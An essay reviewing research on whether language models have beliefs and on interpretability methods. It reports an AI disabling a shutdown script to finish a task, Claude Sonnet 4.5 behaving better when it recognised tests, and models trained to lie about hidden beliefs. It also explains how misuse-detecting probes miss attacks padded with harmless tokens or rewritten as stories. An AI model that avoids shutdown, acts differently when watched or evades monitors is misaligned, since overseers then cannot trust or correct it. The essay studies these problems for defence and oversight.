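Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires under two kinds of theory. Interpretationism, their name for interpretivism, requires that beliefs and desires best explain the model's behaviour. Representationalism, which they associate with Fodor and Dretske, requires the model to have internal states that represent the right things and play the right causal roles.

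Under interpretationism, the case that language models have beliefs is suggestive but undecided. Producing text gives a model many ways to act, and a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs. In bargaining games, GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes adjusted their offers after playing the other side. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe this behavior in terms of what an agent believes about the code and what it is trying to do.

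Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about agents. Users set their goals, each session starts without memories, and their dispositions may be a patchwork left by training and prompts instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two don't seem very serious, because employees also pursue goals other people set, and people who can't form new memories still have beliefs.

A bigger problem is that small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one has the goal of winning at chess and another has no interest in it. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied answers, in which case the model often says things it doesn't believe. But almost any set of answers could fit some story about what a user wanted to hear, so testing this second reply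 would require evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from what it says.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists, who can look for that evidence in the activations. They argue at length that models have internal states with truth conditions, but it remains open whether these states guide behaviour stably enough across different prompts to be beliefs. They therefore conclude that the evidence is inconclusive under both theories, but that representationalists have a clearer way to get more of it.

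### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can supply what is missing. Their main argument relies on a distinction that the philosopher Michael Bratman drew in 1992 between believing something and accepting it. People accept a claim when they treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not they believe it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that the client is innocent, and a cautious builder may accept the highest estimate when planning a budget. Accepted claims guide action, have to be fairly consistent with one another and can concern any subject, so acceptance could meet many of the standards for belief.

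What separates the two is how they change with circumstances:

| Change in circumstances | A belief | A claim accepted for a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence against the claim | should weaken | may stay in place |
| A mistake becomes more costly, but the evidence is the same | should stay much the same | may change |
| The person moves on to a task with another purpose | carries over | may lapse |

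Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with behaviour in many contexts. A language model's context is a conversation, and researchers can vary the model's instructions, its tools and what it has already read. Friedman and Duede want tests that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In a 2025 study they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated the subject or read about it. People can report this result, and be warier of models late in long conversations, without deciding whether the models believe anything.

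They also draw an analogy with fish that sense their surroundings using weak electric fields. Scientists first studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body. The scientists realised that prey produces much more local signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, someone who probes a model on lists of facts about cities may never see the states that matter when it plans or negotiates.

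One objection to relying on behaviour is that it can't distinguish a belief from a good imitation of one. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide evidence for this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained Llama 3.3 70B in several ways to play historical figures, such as Darwin, and examined false claims those figures would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. There they used other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities. They scaled their truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

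| Training | Rise in the probe's score for the falsehoods | Model stands by them when challenged | Model reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Fuller training in a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models in the last two rows behaved similarly, but the probe's score rose more than twice as much in one as in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues take this to show that models can behave similarly despite different degrees of internal change. The comparison is rough because the falsehoods were different. The probe also belongs to the family that von Klinski and colleagues found sensitive to compliance, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track something like the likelihood of a statement. Behaviour did distinguish the model in the first row from the other two, once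 the tests went beyond asking the model who it was. After the lighter training, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time but rarely defended the character's errors.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the same problem in testing lie detectors. Such a test needs models known to believe the opposite of what they say, but establishing that is itself a kind of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned only to repeat the words. The paper examines seven existing families of models trained to hide something and finds little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

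They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One kind assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Because the reasoning might only repeat the training examples, they also tested the models on new tasks where the belief would matter. For example, a model that takes the user to be a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. In 78% of such cases, the better of the two base models acted on the belief it had learned.

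Probes did much worse. The average of a standard deception probe's success rates on lies and on honest answers fell from 85% on models told to lie to 52% on these models. Guessing scores 50%. For a probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?", the average fell from 81% to 65%. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had discarded responses whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief.

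Here varied behaviour was better evidence than any probe, as Friedman and Duede would expect. But the French translations don't show that the model *believes* the user is a woman. It could be accepting this as a premise, as it was trained to do. The behavioural tests can't distinguish the two unless they also change the evidence, for instance by having the user mention being somebody's father.

Friedman and Duede's argument is strongest against a probe that has been tested in only one kind of context, but researchers can test probes in many. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by keeping the answers the same and changing the character. *Believe It or Not* (2025) combines the two approaches in another way, to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. It checks whether the model applies the fact in other settings, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations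 for the fact resemble those for true statements. One method of further training did well on all three, while prompting and direct edits to the model produced shallower or less reliable changes.

None of these tests was designed to separate belief from acceptance. To do that, researchers could ask a model the same question while making the consequences of a mistake more serious, then while adding evidence against its answer, and read the supposed belief each time. A state that changed with the evidence but not with the consequences would behave like a belief. Researchers would still have to edit that state and check whether the model's choices changed accordingly, because a state could track the evidence perfectly and have no more influence on the model's behavior than unit A has on the sum.

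## Which check does each use of interpretability need?

A state with no influence on a model's behaviour can still be useful. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from haemoglobin A1C, a form of haemoglobin with sugar attached. A1C doesn't cause diabetes, but it rises when blood sugar has been high for weeks, so it is a good sign of the disease.

Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, uses biomarkers to distinguish two inferences neuroscientists may want to draw from a decoder. A *predictive* inference goes from brain activity to the conclusion that some mental process is probably taking place. A *functional* inference adds that the activity carries out the process. Suppose activity N₁ carries out a process and always causes activity N₂ elsewhere. A decoder can detect the process equally well from either, but only N₁ helps explain how the brain carries it out. Similarly, a neural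 sign of deception might be reliable enough for a court without being part of how the brain forms an intention to deceive.

High decoding accuracy can't show whether a decoder has found N₁ or N₂. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* cites a study that decoded the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of the points in a brain scan, spread across nearly every major region. These points are too widespread to show which regions do the processing.

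### Three kinds of claim about refusal

Joshi and colleagues make a finer distinction, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example concerns claims about the activations in one layer of a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

| Kind of claim | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
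| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works against new tricks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

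Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the kinds below it in the table. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and 80 after researchers change an activation. The same average increase could come from 20 new refusals and no other changes, or from 40 new refusals and 20 requests that the model used to refuse but now answers.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for this example, because researchers can run each prompt with and without the change. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused *if it had recognised the request as harmful*, researchers need to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and what else to hold fixed.

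In a pilot study, they also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the methods support. That share depends on how one understands verbs such as "encodes", so it is evidence of loose wording, not of false findings.

### Probes as alarms in deployed models

An indicator like N₂ is enough for detection if it is reliable. AI companies now use probes this way to catch people misusing their models. In February 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was deploying probes that monitor Claude's internal activity as it writes. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company also relies on probes to monitor that model for cyber misuse.

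Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of running the first, whereas a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

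The simplest probe tested scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones, probably because harmless tokens pull the average down. Suppose an attack consists of 20 tokens that score 10 each, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2, so the probe flags the attack. If the user adds 9,900 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to about −0.98 and the probe misses the attack.

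Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens is likely to contain a few harmless tokens with high scores. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the team chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. The table gives error rates in per cent.

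| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks spread over a conversation missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Probe that averages ten at a time | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

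The chosen probe handled long prompts well although it was trained only on short ones. It still missed many attacks written as stories, as did the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the other 8% to the language model, the overall error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to Gemini.

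*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only sends the exchange on for a closer check. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found no single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the probes would do alone.

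None of these tests shows whether Gemini or Claude uses the states that the probes read. That didn't matter for the failure on long prompts, which came from how the probe combined its scores. The team found this fault by testing the probe on long prompts, not by intervening on the activations.

Causal role may matter more when a company trains the model further. In the addition network from earlier sections, a monitor could detect that x + y is above 9 by checking whether the idle unit A exceeds 9.5. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose it shrinks them by 1%, and A stays disconnected from the output. Training will keep restoring unit B's weights, because shrinking them causes errors in the output, but it won't restore A's. After 64 steps, A is only about 9.46 even when x + y is 18, so the monitor never triggers again, although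 the network still adds correctly.

A state that the model uses is somewhat less likely to decay in this way, but training can still move the information to other units without changing the output. The deception probe in the previous section also did much worse on models trained to hide a belief than on models simply told to lie. Whoever runs a monitor therefore has to retest it after each round of training, even if the model uses the state.

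### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Changing a model's behaviour takes more than an indicator, since altering N₂ doesn't affect the process N₁ carries out. It can also require a more exact description of the activations. Suppose a network has separate quantities for sentiment, s, and topic, t, but researchers have only found the mixtures u = s + t and v = s − t. They can still read sentiment perfectly, as (u + v)/2. But if they raise u by 2 to change the sentiment, both s and t go up by 1. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with any linear mixture of the right quantities, while steering needs at least the right group of dimensions and editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual quantities.

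It seems obvious that one should find out where a model stores a fact before trying to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They located each fact by causal tracing, a method from Kevin Meng and colleagues that has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In one example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
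2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at one token, and see how much of the probability comes back.

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

To edit a fact, they used Meng's method, ROME, which changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. Meng and colleagues had picked the layer from average tracing results, so one would expect ROME to work best on facts with a large tracing effect in that layer.

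The tracing effect was a poor predictor of editing success. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the same kind of noise that tracing uses.

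They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. On this view, causal tracing may correctly identify where a model carries a fact when it answers a question, but it doesn't show where to intervene.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse question, whether a successful edit shows where in a network something is represented. Makelov and colleagues' work on facts had already given one reason to doubt that it does. ROME gives another, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't show which layer held the fact.

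The check an edit needs is mostly a test of the edit itself. Hase and colleagues scored whether the model still gave the new answer when the question was reworded and whether similar facts stayed the same. If an edit places Paris in another country, for instance, the model should still place Marseille in France. In later work, Joshi and colleagues cite findings that edits can revert when the question is worded differently and that several edits may not work together, which are reasons to test widely. Steering also needs wide testing, since it can work in one layer or on one kind of question and fail in another.

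### From one set of prompts to another

An explanation should also cover prompts that nobody has tried. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever unit D or unit E is active. D responds to openly harmful words and E to requests in code. Researchers test the model only on openly harmful requests, for which E is always 0. Setting D to 0 stops every refusal, so they report that D controls refusal.

Their intervention was sound, and its effect was as large as possible. But on a request in code, E is 1 and the model refuses whatever they do to D. Testing additional openly harmful requests wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, they would have to test requests in code or examine the other inputs to the decision.

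Joshi and colleagues describe real cases of this kind, such as an ablation that suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts although the supposed circuit proves brittle on others. They also distinguish between a change to part of the model being *sufficient* to alter a behaviour and that part being *necessary* for it, since the model may produce the behaviour by another route. Researchers can test for both by restoring the part's normal activations in a disrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, then disrupting the part in a normal run to see whether the behaviour disappears. In the example, D would pass both tests on openly harmful requests, so passing both supports a claim only about the kinds of prompt tested.

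An explanation differs most from an alarm here. An alarm that reads only D would also miss requests in code, but its operator could measure how often it misses them and add another alarm. Someone who explains refusal by D alone will make wrong predictions without knowing which ones.

### Is success on the task enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team argues that researchers should choose a *proxy task*, an objective test that they can run on today's models and that tracks a goal they care about. They should then try the simplest methods first and use whichever method does best on the task.

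*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in alignment tests before its release, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The paper stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The team didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test, but researchers do need to rule out that the subtraction itself caused the misbehaviour, for instance by comparing it with other changes of the same size.

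The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. Part of that work went into reconstructing activations more accurately, but the team found it hard to say what the improvements meant. It learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that probes built on a few interpretable features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and finding that they mostly didn't.

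Another case needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations of that success under which the method would still fail at the real goal. They cite the same disappointing probes as evidence. They think the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new data, and that a theory of what the data can determine would have made the failure predictable. But they offer this explanation after the fact, so it supports their theory less than a successful prediction would have.

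*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a more hostile critique, argues that if methods are judged against baselines that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep the methods that score well rather than those that produce understanding. This is a real risk, but the DeepMind team allows the task to be a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about the model, which rewards understanding directly. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too far. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, and to test on different data.

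The two positions are closer than they first appear, and the stronger form of each seems wrong. Passing one benchmark is not enough to show that a monitor will keep working. But if it has worked on many varied samples of real traffic, that is a good reason to expect it to work on next week's, even if no one knows why it works, provided the traffic and the model stay much the same.

Knowing why a measure works helps most with cases unlike those it was tested on. The A1C test for diabetes depends on how long red blood cells have been exposed to sugar, so doctors know that it can read too low in patients whose red cells die early. They use another test for these patients. Someone who knew only that A1C had predicted diabetes in thousands of people would have no reason to single them out. Similarly, anyone who understood how the first Gemini probe averaged its scores could have predicted that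 it would fail on long prompts.

How much understanding a use requires therefore depends partly on how well we can test it in advance. Google can count false alarms on a million ordinary prompts. But there is no way to collect examples of how a future model behaves when it first has a real opportunity to do serious harm, so a claim that a probe would catch that behavior must be based partly on an explanation of why the probe works.
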